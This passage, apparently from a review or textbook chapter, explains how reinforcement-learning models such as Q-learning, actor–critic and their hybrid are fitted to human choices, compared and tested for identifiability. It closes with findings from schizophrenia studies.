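The hybrid model that Hernaus and colleagues fitted has six free parameters: learning rates for the critic, the actor and the Q-learner, an inverse temperature, a mixing weight and a share of random choices. Trying 20 values of each would mean running 64 million combinations through 320 trials for each participant. Researchers instead use optimisation programs, which start from one combination and repeatedly make small changes that raise the log-likelihood until no small change does. The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate if no other combination has a higher log-likelihood.

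A search for the parameters that maximize the log-likelihood may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Wilson and Collins show a model with only two parameters, one for working memory and one for the learning rate, whose log-likelihood has several separate peaks. They recommend repeating the search from random starting points and keeping the best result. They also suggest plotting the best log-likelihood against the number of starts, since the curve flattens once further starts stop finding anything better. In their example, starts after the third improved the fit very little, but models with more parameters need more starts. Collins used ten starting points for every participant, running all ten for each of four possible working-memory capacities.

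Maximum likelihood fits each participant separately, so its estimates are erratic for people with few informative trials. Hierarchical Bayesian fitting assumes that participants' parameters come from a common population distribution, and estimates that distribution together with each person's parameters. Suppose one person's choices alone suggest a learning rate of 0.9, while the group average is 0.4. If the uncertainty in that person's estimate is about as large as the spread across the group, the hierarchical estimate will be about halfway between, near 0.65. If the person had completed many informative trials, it would stay close to 0.9.

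This borrowing usually improves individual estimates, but it depends on the assumed population being roughly right. Someone who learns in an unusual way will look more ordinary than they are. Molinaro and Collins use a version called hierarchical Bayesian inference, which also compares the models while fitting them. It first fits every model to every participant separately, then adjusts the estimates according to the probability that each model describes each participant. A participant who almost certainly follows another rule therefore has little influence on the population values for Q-learning. Because this weighting may also make the adjusted parameters of the losing models unreliable, Molinaro and Collins used the separate fits to simulate those models.

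### Choosing between models

A hybrid contains both pure rules as special cases, so its best log-likelihood can never be lower than theirs. Some of its advantage will come from fitting accidents in the data. Two common scores correct for this by charging for parameters:

AIC = −2LL + 2k

BIC = −2LL + k ln(T)

LL is the maximum log-likelihood, k is the number of free parameters, and T is the number of choices. AIC is the Akaike information criterion, and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. A lower score is better on both.

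The scores can disagree. For example, on 320 trials, a hybrid with six parameters might reach a log-likelihood of −170, and a Q-learning model with three parameters might reach −176.

| | Log-likelihood | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | −170 | 6 | 352.0 | 374.6 |
| Q-learning | −176 | 3 | 358.0 | 369.3 |

AIC favours the hybrid and BIC favours Q-learning. The hybrid's three extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by 6 units, which is more than the AIC penalty of 3 but less than the BIC penalty of 8.7. Whether a participant is classified as mixing two rules may therefore depend on the score used. Wilson and Collins advise testing the scores on simulated data, where the true model is known. Collins did this for mixtures with working memory, found that BIC penalised the complex models too heavily, and used AIC. BIC could be the better choice for another experiment.

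Researchers could avoid penalties by using cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. This is harder than usual with learning data because each choice depends on earlier ones, so researchers cannot simply set aside a random selection of trials.

AIC and BIC score models on one participant's data at a time. For a whole group, Molinaro and Collins report each model's responsibility, the probability that it generated a participant's data, averaged over participants. They also report each model's exceedance probability, the probability that it is the most common model in the population. The protected exceedance probability also allows for the possibility that apparent differences in model frequency are due to chance.

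The difference between these measures is clear in one of their datasets, which has 800 participants and five candidate models. The winner was a Q-learning model in which people are rewarded partly by points and partly by knowing that they picked the best option available. Its protected exceedance probability was 1, but its average responsibility was only 0.34. The hybrid of Q-learning and actor–critic had 0.20, a model that rescales outcomes 0.19, win-stay-lose-shift 0.19 and ordinary Q-learning 0.08. The winning model was therefore certain to be the most common of the five, but it accounted for only about a third of participants. A reader who saw only the exceedance probability might conclude that people in general learn as this model describes, which the result does not support.

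### Recovering known answers

Before trusting a fitted parameter, a researcher can test the fitting procedure through parameter recovery: simulating agents with chosen parameters, fitting the same model to their choices, and comparing the estimates with the true values.

Wilson and Collins did this for the delta rule and softmax on their two slot machines, simulating 1,000 agents for 1,000 trials each. Recovery was fairly good overall, and best for inverse temperatures between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning-rate estimates were also less accurate. When the inverse temperature is near zero, the learning rate hardly affects the choices, and when it is very high, increasing it further barely changes them.

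Recovery also shows what happens when the fitted model lacks a parameter it needs. Wilson and Collins simulated agents that preferred one side of the screen. When they fitted a model without a side preference, they recovered both the learning rate and the inverse temperature poorly, and adding the missing parameter greatly improved the estimates of both. For a hybrid, the researcher should check the mixing weight in the same way and look for correlations among the estimates. If the simulated mixing weights and learning rates were unrelated but the recovered ones are correlated, the fit is compensating for errors in one with errors in the other.

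Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. The researcher simulates agents from every candidate, fits all the candidates to each agent, and counts the winners. The table of counts is called a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one, with 100 simulated agents from each of three models:

| Model that generated the data | Q-learning fits best | Actor–critic fits best | Hybrid fits best |
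|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Actor–critic | 15 | 82 | 3 |
| Hybrid | 40 | 25 | 35 |

The rows of the table show how often the procedure recognises each model. It identifies 90 per cent of the Q-learners but only 35 per cent of the hybrids, probably because the penalty for extra parameters is too strong for the amount of data. In a population of only hybrids, the procedure would classify 40 per cent as Q-learners, 25 per cent as actor–critic learners and 35 per cent as hybrids.

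With a real participant, the researcher knows which model won and wants to know which one generated the data, so the table has to be read downwards. The hybrid won for 40 agents, 35 of which were hybrids, so a hybrid win is 88 per cent reliable. Q-learning won for 145 agents, 90 of which were Q-learners, so a Q-learning win is 62 per cent reliable. The procedure recognises Q-learners best, but a Q-learning win is less reliable because Q-learning also wins for many agents that other models generated. Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities the inversion matrix. In their five-model example, the most complex model won for only 30 per cent of the agents it had generated, but 97 per cent of its wins were correct.

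These percentages assume that the three kinds of agent are equally common. If 80 per cent of people were hybrids and 10 per cent followed each pure rule, classifying a participant as a Q-learner would be right only 21 per cent of the time, and the participant would be a hybrid in three cases out of four.

The confusion matrix also depends on the parameters of the simulated agents. When Wilson and Collins raised all the inverse temperatures by 1, which made choices less random, their models became much easier to tell apart. A matrix built from unusually consistent agents will therefore overstate how well the models can be distinguished in an experiment with erratic participants, so Wilson and Collins recommend simulating with the range of parameters that people actually show. In three of the datasets that Molinaro and Collins analysed, the least recognisable of the five models was correctly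 identified for 53 per cent of the agents simulated from it, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. At the group level, the correct model's exceedance probability was 1 every time. Their method is evidently much better at identifying the most common model in a sample than at classifying an individual.

### Running the fitted model on its own

The tests so far measure how well a model predicts the next choice from all the previous ones. Musslick (2025) distinguishes this predictive performance from generative performance, in which the model produces a whole sequence of choices by itself. A model can do well at one and badly at the other.

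Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that a model should be rejected if it cannot generate the behaviour it is meant to explain, however well it scores. Wilson and Collins retell one of their demonstrations. A simulated reinforcement learner chooses between two options, and partway through, the good option becomes the bad one. Two models, both wrong, are compared as explanations of its choices. One tends to repeat earlier choices regardless of reward, and the other is win-stay-lose-shift.

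The repeating model fits better because the learner usually repeats its last choice. Even after the reversal, the model starts predicting the new option once the learner has switched. When the model runs alone, it doesn't receive the learner's choices, and its own choices don't depend on reward, so a change in payoffs doesn't make it switch. Win-stay-lose-shift can reverse, but its worse fit suggests that it also lacks something.

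A model can also fit an agent's choices well when the agent learns in a different way. Wilson and Collins describe a task with three pictures and three buttons, in which the first button is correct for two of the pictures and the third button for the remaining one. A "blind" agent that ignores the pictures learns to press the first button and is right two-thirds of the time. An agent that learns separately about each picture, but chooses rather randomly, levels off at about the same accuracy. When Wilson and Collins fitted the picture-learning model to both agents, it assigned higher probabilities to the blind agent's choices than to the picture-learning agent's, because the blind agent was less random. They then simulated the model with the parameters fitted to the blind agent, and it learned all three pictures and scored far better than the blind agent had, which showed that it was the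 wrong model for that agent.

A transfer test can be a particularly demanding check on a hybrid model. Hernaus and colleagues fitted their model only to the learning phase, so it could not adapt to the transfer choices. They then used each participant's final stored quantities to simulate the transfer phase 250 times. Molinaro and Collins fitted both phases together. This bases the estimates partly on the choices where the rules' predictions differ most, but makes the transfer test a less independent check. In their new experiment, fitting the learning phase alone did not change the results.

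How a simulation uses the participant's actual choices affects how well it tests the model. In the gain and loss experiment by Gold and colleagues, patients with severe loss of motivation and pleasure were more accurate at avoiding losses than at winning gains. The original simulations of the hybrid gave almost no difference for this group. Yousefi, Paulk and colleagues (2019), in *COMPASS*, refitted an equivalent hybrid to 63 of the participants with a different statistical method, estimating nearly all the parameters, whereas the original analysis had set most of them in advance. Their version gave a difference in the right direction, but they obtained it from coefficients fitted to each person's accuracy. This is easier than generating the choices from scratch, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the hybrid would behave like these patients if it made its own choices.

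Palminteri and colleagues surveyed about 300 studies published in leading journals since 2009 and found that up to 82 per cent of those with computational models did not report simulations. They regard a failed simulation as more conclusive than a successful one, because a model that cannot produce an observed effect stays rejected, while later data may still contradict a model that has passed. This is right for the exact model that failed, but it is less clear for the learning rule inside it. The failure may come from the softmax, a fixed parameter or a missing tendency to repeat choices, and the same rule might succeed in a different model. Wilson and Collins also acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for how closely a simulation must match the observed behaviour.

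### Models that nobody simulated

Parameter and model recovery use agents that the researcher has programmed, so they can show that an experiment distinguishes between the candidate models but provide no information about other models.

The Q-learner that rescales outcomes has no critic and no response weights. After training on the gain and loss pairs, it values the option that frequently avoids a loss at 0.9 and the worse option of the gain pair at 0.1. With an inverse temperature of 5, it picks the loss-avoiding option over the other 98 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for ordinary Q-learning. If a researcher considers only Q-learning, actor–critic and their hybrid, the fit will assign most of the weight to the actor–critic, since that is the only component that can prefer the loss-avoiding option.

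A confusion matrix for those three models would not reveal the wrong conclusion, even with 100 in every diagonal cell. Scores would not reveal it either, because AIC and BIC only rank the candidates, and responsibilities always add up to 1 across the models included. If Molinaro and Collins had left out the rescaling model, its 19 per cent would have gone to the other models.

Comparing simulations with the real data offers a better chance of noticing that the mixture is missing something, because the real data come from the true process. Collins revised an established mixture of working memory and reward learning after such a comparison. The mixture reproduced the learning curves in six datasets. But when people had many associations to learn at once, they did little to avoid repeating their mistakes, while simulations of every version of the mixture repeated too few. This mismatch showed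 that the model was wrong but not how to fix it. Collins had to come up with a candidate, a habit-like process that strengthens whatever response the person makes, and then fit and simulate that too. It reproduced the errors, though Collins notes that an untested version of reward learning might also do so.

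## Why different learning rules can produce the same choices

A researcher may be unable to identify an agent's learning rule even when it is among the candidates, because another rule gives every choice the same probability. Other pairs of rules give different probabilities, but the difference is too small to detect in an experiment of normal length. Algebra shows which rules match exactly, and the simplest case occurs within the delta rule.

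### Correcting an error or keeping an average

Multiplying out the bracket in the delta rule gives

Q + α(r − Q) = (1 − α)Q + αr

An agent that follows the left-hand side compares the reward with what it expected and corrects its value by a fraction of the difference. An agent that follows the right-hand side keeps a running average without making this comparison, shrinking the old value a little and adding a share of the new reward. Suppose α = 0.2, the stored value is 0.5 and the reward is 1. The error-correcting agent computes an error of 0.5 and adds a fifth of it to the stored value, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The averaging agent keeps four-fifths of the stored value and adds a fifth of the reward, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

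The two agents hold the same value after every trial, so their choice probabilities are the same in any task. A good fit of the delta rule is therefore no evidence that the agent computes prediction errors. Showing that it does requires evidence from inside the agent, such as neural recordings or a program's code. Engineers treat the two forms as interchangeable, and *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives both in a single line.

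An agent could also produce the same choices from a list of past rewards, without storing any values. Under the softmax, the log-odds of choosing B (the logarithm of the probability of B divided by the probability of A) are β(Q_B − Q_A). *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* analyses a variant of Q-learning in which the value of the machine that the agent did not play also shrinks by the fraction α. A reward from B received m trials ago then adds βα(1 − α)^(m−1) to the log-odds, and a reward from A subtracts the same amount. With α = 0.2 and β = 5, a reward on the last trial changes the log-odds by 1, one on the trial before by 0.8, and one on the trial before that by 0.64. This model is a logistic regression of choices on past rewards. It matches the Q-learning variant exactly if the values start at zero, and otherwise very closely once the starting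 values have faded.

The ordinary delta rule does not match this regression, because it changes a machine's value only when the agent plays that machine. A payoff from A therefore fades only when the agent plays A again, no matter how many times it plays B in between. An observer can tell from the choices whether rewards fade in this way or with every trial, but not whether the agent computes an error.

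### The unit of reward

The equivalence between doubling the worth of every coin and doubling β holds for any other factor too. Suppose that every reward is k times as large and that the stored values start at zero. The delta rule then produces values that are k times as large on every trial, since

kQ + α(kr − kQ) = k[Q + α(r − Q)]

If β is also k times smaller, the softmax input is still (β/k) × kQ = βQ, so no choice probability changes. For example, before trial 3 of the slot-machine record, Q_B was 0.16 and Q_A was 0, so with β = 5 the log-odds of B were 0.8. If the researcher counts each coin as 10 points, Q_B is 1.6, and β = 0.5 gives log-odds of 0.8 again.

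Molinaro and Collins use this freedom when they divide the points in some tasks by 10 or 100 before fitting, which makes the estimates of β comparable across models. The same freedom makes a fitted β ambiguous. If one group of participants has a lower β than another, its members may care less about the coins or choose more erratically, and both explanations fit their choices equally well.

Choices can still show the ratios between rewards, because k cancels out of them. A task that sometimes pays one coin and sometimes ten can show whether ten coins count for ten times as much as one, but not how much one coin is worth to the person.

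### A mixing weight that choices cannot determine

In the hybrid model from the previous section, which feeds hQ + (1 − h)W into the softmax, changing the mixing weight h can partly compensate for a change in the actor's learning rate α_A. Changing β as well can compensate fully, if the response weights start at zero and the model does not normalise them.

The derivation starts from the observed record, in which the choices and rewards are fixed. The critic's value V depends only on those rewards and on the critic's own learning rate, so its errors do not depend on the actor at all. Each time the agent chooses an action, the actor adds α_A times the critic's error to that action's weight. After any number of trials,

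W(a) = α_A U(a)

where U(a) is the sum of the critic's errors on the trials when the agent chose a. The softmax multiplies the mixture by β, so it works with

βhQ(a) + β(1 − h)α_A U(a)

The three parameters β, h and α_A affect choices only through two numbers, βh and β(1 − h)α_A. The data can determine those two numbers, but many combinations of the three parameters produce them:

| Mixing weight h | Inverse temperature β | Actor's learning rate α_A | βh | β(1 − h)α_A |
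|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.057 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 0.533 | 3 | 0.4 |

These three agents have identical choice probabilities in every record, even though a researcher could describe one as relying mostly on its actor–critic and another as relying mostly on Q-learning. Only the researcher's limits on the parameters narrow the range of possible values for h. In this example, h can be at most 0.88 if α_A cannot exceed 1, and at least 0.12 if β cannot exceed 25.

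A transfer test cannot determine the size of h, because the agent's choices in it depend on the same two numbers. It can make both estimates more precise and provide good evidence that both are above zero, which means that both rules contribute. The size of h matters because a study's main conclusion can depend on it. Yousefi and colleagues describe the relative influence of the two rules as the key parameter in the schizophrenia analysis by Gold and colleagues. In a hybrid without normalisation, an apparent difference in h between patients and healthy people could just as well be a difference in β and α_A.

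Molinaro and Collins normalise the response weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, which changes the role of α_A. After the first trial of the slot-machine record, B's weight is 1 whatever α_A is. After the win on A in trial 3, the weights of A and B are 0.14 and 0.86 if α_A = 0.2, and 0.25 and 0.75 if α_A = 0.4. The learning rate now sets only how much recent errors count relative to older ones, because the overall size of the weights is fixed. This makes β(1 − h) identifiable separately from α_A, and together with βh it gives both β and h.

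The resulting h still depends on the reward units. Suppose a normalised hybrid has β = 5 and h = 0.6, and each coin is then counted as 10 points instead of 1. Dividing β by 10 no longer restores the original choices, because the Q-values are ten times larger but the normalised weights still add up to 1 in absolute size. The choices stay the same if β becomes 2.3, h becomes 0.13 and α_A is divided by 10. Mixing weights of 0.6 in one study and 0.13 in another could therefore describe identical learners if the studies coded rewards differently.

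### When a policy contains the values

Learning values and learning a policy directly look like very different processes, but under certain conditions they are closely related. The link appears when the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, in addition to its reward. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, multiplied by 1/β. With this bonus, the best policy in a bandit task is exactly the softmax of the average payoffs with inverse temperature β. Taking logarithms gives

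Q(a) = V + (1/β) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is its average payoff and V is the most that the agent can expect from reward and bonus together. If the machines pay 0.2 and 0.8 on average and β is 5, the best policy takes B with probability 0.95 and V is 0.81. The formula then returns 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80 for B and 0.81 − 0.61 = 0.20 for A. An agent that stores this policy and the single number V has the same information as one that stores both action values.

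Without V, the policy gives only the difference of 0.6 between the machines. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) notes that in learning, too, the policy gradient leaves open a constant that could be added to the values of all the actions in a state. A gain pair and a loss pair have the same differences in value and are separated only by such a constant.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the relation to tasks with several steps. If taking action a in state s leads to the state s′, then

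V(s) − γV(s′) = r − (1/β) log π(a | s)

They proved that, when the entropy bonus has a positive weight, a policy and a set of values satisfy this equation for every state and action if and only if they are optimal. They then built a learning algorithm that reduces violations of the equation. In one version, a single network serves as both actor and critic. When that version looks only one step ahead, it becomes a form of Q-learning. There is no clear answer to whether an agent like this has a separate critic.

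The result of Nachum and colleagues describes where learning ends, and an agent in a short experiment may still be far from that point. Schulman and colleagues compared the learning steps themselves. They substituted the formula for Q into the squared error that a Q-learner tries to reduce, and the average step split into two parts. One part is a policy-gradient step, and the other corrects V, as a critic would. In a bandit task, their Q-learner is simply the delta rule with softmax choices. The equivalence needs four conditions:

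- The policy learner must aim for reward plus the entropy bonus, or for reward minus a similar penalty for departing from some reference policy.
- The agent must choose by the softmax of its current values, with the same β as in the bonus.
- The equality holds for average steps. Individual steps differ because of chance in the choices and rewards.
- The policy learner must correct its critic at a particular speed relative to its actor, which depends on β.

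The last condition was a problem in practice. When Schulman and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games, their usual actor–critic gave the critic's error a weight of 0.5, but the equivalence required a weight of 100. Both methods learned unstably with the larger weight, and the researchers had to rescale the Q-learner's steps before it closely matched the actor–critic. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) gives a shorter argument and likewise limits its claim to average results after training to the optimum.

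The actor–critic models that psychologists fit do not usually meet the first condition, because they have no entropy bonus. As long as B gives more reward on average, the gap between the response weights keeps growing, so the agent chooses A less and less often. By contrast, a Q-learner with β = 5 whose values settle at 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B goes on choosing A about 5 per cent of the time. A long session on an ordinary bandit could therefore separate these two models, although a Q-learner whose β rises with practice would also choose A less and less often. Researchers compare the two families on the same choices. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, for example, fits Q-learning, REINFORCE and actor–critic models to the behaviour of mice. Such comparisons can still be informative despite the theorems, but the theorems are a reason to report the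 exact version of each model.

### Repeating a choice or learning more from success

Many studies report that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. These studies usually fit a model with two learning rates, α₊ for positive prediction errors and α₋ for negative ones, and find that α₊ is larger. When participants also see the outcome of the option they rejected, they seem to learn more from outcomes that support their choice, including bad outcomes for the rejected option, a pattern researchers call confirmation bias.

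People may also repeat choices regardless of the outcome, which is perseveration. A common model gives each option a choice trace C, a fading record of how often the agent has chosen it recently. After each trial, the trace of the chosen option moves towards 1 by a fraction τ of the remaining distance, and the trace of the other option moves towards 0 by the same fraction. The log-odds of choosing B become

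β(Q_B − Q_A) + φ(C_B − C_A)

where φ sets the strength of perseveration. Suppose that β = 5, φ = 1 and τ = 0.2, that the value of the chosen option is 0.5, and that both traces are 0.5. The table shows how much one trial changes the log-odds in favour of the chosen option.

| Learner | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.2, no perseveration | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Learning rate 0.2, with perseveration | +0.7 | −0.3 |
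| Learning rates 0.28 and 0.12, no perseveration | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Perseveration adds 0.2 after either outcome. This makes wins seem to have a larger effect and losses a smaller one, as does a larger learning rate for positive errors. The match is only approximate over several trials, because the traces and the values change differently. After a second win in a row, the log-odds rise by another 0.56 with perseveration and by 0.50 with unequal learning rates. An experimenter has to detect differences of this size from partly random choices.

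Katahira pointed out in 2018 that fitting a model without perseveration to an agent that perseverates will produce a false difference between learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed this with simulated agents and showed that the reverse error also occurs. When agents had unequal learning rates and no perseveration, fitting a model with perseveration and a single learning rate falsely indicated perseveration. A model with both perseveration and separate learning rates recovered the true parameters in their simulations.

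They then tested 143 people online. When they fitted a model with only unequal learning rates, the usual bias appeared. It remained when they added a tendency to repeat the most recent choice, but disappeared when the trace covered several earlier choices. They also reanalysed two experiments, with 20 people in each, that Palminteri and others had published in 2017 as evidence of confirmation bias. When participants saw only the outcome of their own choice, the bias disappeared. When they saw both outcomes, it shrank but was still detectable. In a different task by Niv and others, people had learned more from negative errors, and controlling for perseveration did not change this result.

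*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) found more support for the bias. It reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people, including data from researchers who had questioned the bias. Adding a gradual choice trace to the model significantly reduced the estimated bias, but it remained in most experiments and in the combined data.

Both reanalyses assume that a model with both perseveration and learning asymmetry correctly separates their effects. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, argue that it often does not. They fitted a model with perseveration and equal learning rates to each participant in ten published experiments, then used the fitted parameters to simulate 1,001 new datasets per participant. When they fitted the model with both features to these datasets, they found a learning asymmetry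 in nearly every experiment, although the simulated agents had none. Earlier simulations by Sugawara and Katahira covered only one task design and a particular range of parameters, which may explain why their results looked more reassuring.

Part of the error came from the fitting method. Many of these studies use a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are likely, that pulls the estimate of φ towards zero. The model then fits the remaining repetition with unequal learning rates. Fitting by maximum likelihood, without a prior, reduced the false bias but did not remove it. In simulations of one design, the false bias remained significant up to about 7,000 trials without the prior and about 100,000 with it. These experiments usually have 200 to 400 trials.

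Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias in each experiment with the false bias that perseveration alone would produce. The difference between the learning rates passed this test in five of the ten experiments and in the combined data. The evidence now favours a real bias on average, probably smaller than the early estimates, but the evidence is much weaker for any single experiment and weaker still for an individual. This is a problem for studies that link learning-rate biases to psychiatric conditions, because if people with a condition perseverate more, the fitted model could show a difference in how they learn from outcomes when there is none.

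In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) tested which tendency would be more useful by simulating populations of 1,000 agents over 200 generations, with the least accurate agents leaving no descendants. A larger learning rate for positive than for negative errors evolved in almost every stable environment, while perseveration depended much more on the environment and the starting population. This makes a positive learning bias more plausible in general but cannot show which tendency produced a particular person's choices.

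### Designs that separate them

Perseveration can also produce several behavioural patterns that researchers had proposed as signs of unequal learning rates. An agent with a confirmation bias will develop a strong preference between two equally good options, and will be slow to switch when the better option becomes the worse one. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found both patterns in simulated perseverating agents with equal learning rates. A choice between a safe option and a risky one with the same average payoff distinguishes the two better, because a strong confirmation bias favours the risky option and perseveration favours the safe one. But in their simulations, a bias of the size usually found in people was too weak to produce a preference for risk.

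Katahira's own test measures how two successive outcomes combine. In the averaging form of the delta rule, with learning rates of 0.28 for wins and 0.12 for losses, a win leaves 72 per cent of the old value in place and a loss leaves 88 per cent. The earlier outcome therefore matters less when the later one is a win. With equal learning rates, it matters the same amount in both cases. A regression that predicts whether people repeat a choice can detect this difference as an interaction between the last two rewards. The test worked for positive perseveration in the reversal task for which Katahira designed it. However, in an ordinary bandit with reward probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent, Vidal-Perez and colleagues found the same interaction in agents with equal learning rates, at every level of perseveration they tried.

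Forced choices may help distinguish a learning-rate bias from perseveration, because the participant sees an outcome without having chosen it. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments that found the bias only after free choices, which fits the idea that people favour outcomes that confirm their decisions. But if a choice trace records only free choices, perseveration would also produce a false bias after free choices alone, so this result can't show by itself which explanation is right.

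Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a new task in which the two explanations predict different choices. It has four options whose payoffs vary around an average:

| Option | Average payoff | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| High, wide | 2 | 1 |
| High, narrow | 2 | 0.5 |
| Low, wide | 1 | 1 |
| Low, narrow | 1 | 0.5 |

During learning, participants choose between the high, wide option and the low, narrow one, and between the high, narrow option and the low, wide one. They see both payoffs each time, and most people will usually choose the high option. Participants with a confirmation bias give extra weight to unusually good payoffs from the option they chose and unusually bad payoffs from the one they rejected. They therefore overestimate the high options and underestimate the low ones, and both errors are larger when the payoffs vary widely. With learning rates of 0.28 and 0.12, the values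 settle near 2.34 for the wide high option and 2.17 for the narrow high one, and near 0.66 for the wide low option and 0.83 for the narrow low one.

A transfer test then pairs the two high options with each other and the two low options with each other. Confirmation bias predicts a preference for the wide option in the high pair and the narrow option in the low pair. Perseveration predicts no preference in either pair, because participants have chosen the two options in each about equally often. A taste for risk predicts a preference for the wide option in both pairs. The design has been tested on simulated learners, so it is not yet known how clearly people show the pattern. Other processes also make agents repeat their choices, such as learning rates that fall over time and random errors in updating, and each would need its own simulations in this task.

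### Three kinds of ambiguity

More data of the same kind can resolve an ambiguity if the rules give different probabilities for at least some choices in the task. This is true of perseveration and unequal learning rates, but telling them apart may take an impractical amount of data. A trial in Sugawara and Katahira's online experiment lasted about four seconds, so 7,000 trials would take nearly eight hours, and participants might well change how they learn in that time. Using a better task can be more practical than adding trials, even when more trials would eventually be enough.

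Some learning rules produce the same choices on every trial of one task but different choices in another, so only a new task can separate them. Suppose one agent learns faster from positive prediction errors and another learns faster from wins. If every payoff is 0 or 1 and the stored values start between 0 and 1, a win always produces a positive error and a loss a negative one, so the two agents learn identically. They differ when an agent expects three coins and gets two, because the payoff is a win but the prediction error is negative.

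Molinaro and Collins discuss a similar case, comparing the model that rescales outcomes with one that uses only the internal reward for getting the best available outcome. When the only outcomes are 0 and 1, both models leave them unchanged. When three options pay 14, 50 and 86 points, the rescaling model assigns the middle one 0.5 and the other model assigns it 0.

Choice data cannot distinguish an agent that corrects errors from one that keeps the equivalent average. Nor can they separate the absolute worth of a reward from the inverse temperature, or identify the mixing weight in a hybrid whose response weights start at zero and are free to grow. In each case, the alternatives give the same formulas for the choice probabilities in every task. The researcher can fix a unit by convention, report only the combinations that the data determine, or look for evidence other than choices.

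Repeating parameter recovery with 300, 3,000 and then 30,000 trials can help to show which kind of ambiguity a study faces. If the estimates converge on the true values, the experiment needs more data. If they stay spread out, the researcher can try a different task. If that fails too, the researcher can look for a formula like the one for βh and β(1 − h)α_A. These checks are best done without priors, or with several different ones, because a prior can make the fit return a single, stable value for h even when the choices cannot determine it.

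## Experiments with gains, losses and new pairings

The hybrid of Q-learning and actor–critic learning comes from research on schizophrenia. Besides delusions and hallucinations, many patients have negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation and pleasure, which medication does little to relieve. Gold and colleagues proposed in 2012 that patients with strong negative symptoms still learn from prediction errors but have trouble representing how much reward an action brings. In the hybrid model, such patients would have a low mixing weight h, so their choices would depend more on response weights and less on Q-values.

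Later studies have tested whether patients really choose differently and whether their fitted weights are lower. A lower weight could also have a different cause from the one Gold and colleagues suggested.

### The 2012 experiment

Gold and colleagues tested 47 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder (which combines symptoms of schizophrenia with episodes of depression or mania) and 28 healthy controls. Participants learned the gain and loss pairs described earlier by choosing between pictures of landscapes, with five cents at stake on each trial. They saw the outcome only for the picture they had chosen.

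Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2017) recount in *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy* that the transfer test included a choice between the picture that most often won a coin and the one that most often avoided losing one. This comparison was the most important because a person who relies only on prediction errors should have no preference. Controls clearly preferred the winning picture, but patients with strong negative symptoms did not. These patients had also learned the gain pairs less well than controls, though they learned to avoid losses about as well. When Gold and colleagues fitted the hybrid model, these patients had lower mixing weights, so actor–critic learning explained more of their choices.

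The lower weight explains the transfer choices better than it explains the learning. Each rule learns gain pairs about as well as loss pairs, so shifting weight between them should not make a person worse at winning than at avoiding losses. This may be why the original simulations did not reproduce this difference.

Choices in another pairing in the test are evidence against pure Q-learning in people generally. Molinaro and Collins pooled the patients and controls and found that participants chose the frequent loss-avoiders over the infrequent winners about 60 per cent of the time, whereas an ordinary Q-learner would prefer the winners. Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues also found that healthy people preferred the loss-avoiders.

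### Repeating the experiment

Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues checked the 2012 results with 64 patients and 19 controls. All five patients in their pilot study failed to learn with the landscape pictures, so the researchers made the task easier by using drawings of everyday objects, marking the gain and loss pairs with green and red bars, and replacing the messages "Not a winner" and "Keep your money!" with a plain white circle. They then analysed the 57 patients and 18 controls who had learned better than chance.

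This time every group preferred the frequent winner to the frequent loss-avoider, including the patients with the most severe loss of motivation and pleasure. The groups did not differ significantly in the transfer test. The difference closest to significance (p = 0.051) ran contrary to the 2012 finding, because patients chose the infrequent winner over the loss-avoider slightly more often than controls did, as Q-learning would predict. Patients learned less accurately overall, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for processing speed and verbal intelligence.

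This is only a partial failure to replicate, since the control group was small and the task had changed. For instance, the white circle could have made the loss-avoider less attractive to everyone, because it looks the same in both kinds of pair, whereas "Keep your money!" presents an avoided loss as a success.

In the largest study to fit the hybrid to patients, *Using Computational Modeling to Capture Schizophrenia-Specific Reinforcement Learning Differences and Their Implications*, Geana, Barch and colleagues (2022) used the landscape pictures again. They tested 120 patients with schizophrenia who were taking antipsychotic medication, 44 who had not taken any for at least a month, 60 people with bipolar disorder and psychosis, and 72 controls. The average mixing weight was 0.69 in controls, 0.48 in medicated patients and 0.55 in unmedicated patients. The bipolar group did not differ significantly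 from the controls or from the patients with schizophrenia. Medication is unlikely to fully explain the lower weights in schizophrenia, since unmedicated patients had them too.

The groups differed less clearly in their choices. Controls picked the frequent winner over the frequent loss-avoider 64.5 per cent of the time and unmedicated patients did so 54.5 per cent of the time, a significant difference. Geana and colleagues report no such difference for the medicated patients, although this group had the lowest mixing weights, which are meant to explain this choice.

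One complication is that their version of the hybrid also includes forgetting. Between learning and the transfer test, each Q-value moves a fraction d of the way back to its starting value, which is zero. The Q-values therefore enter the transfer choices as

h(1 − d)Q(a)

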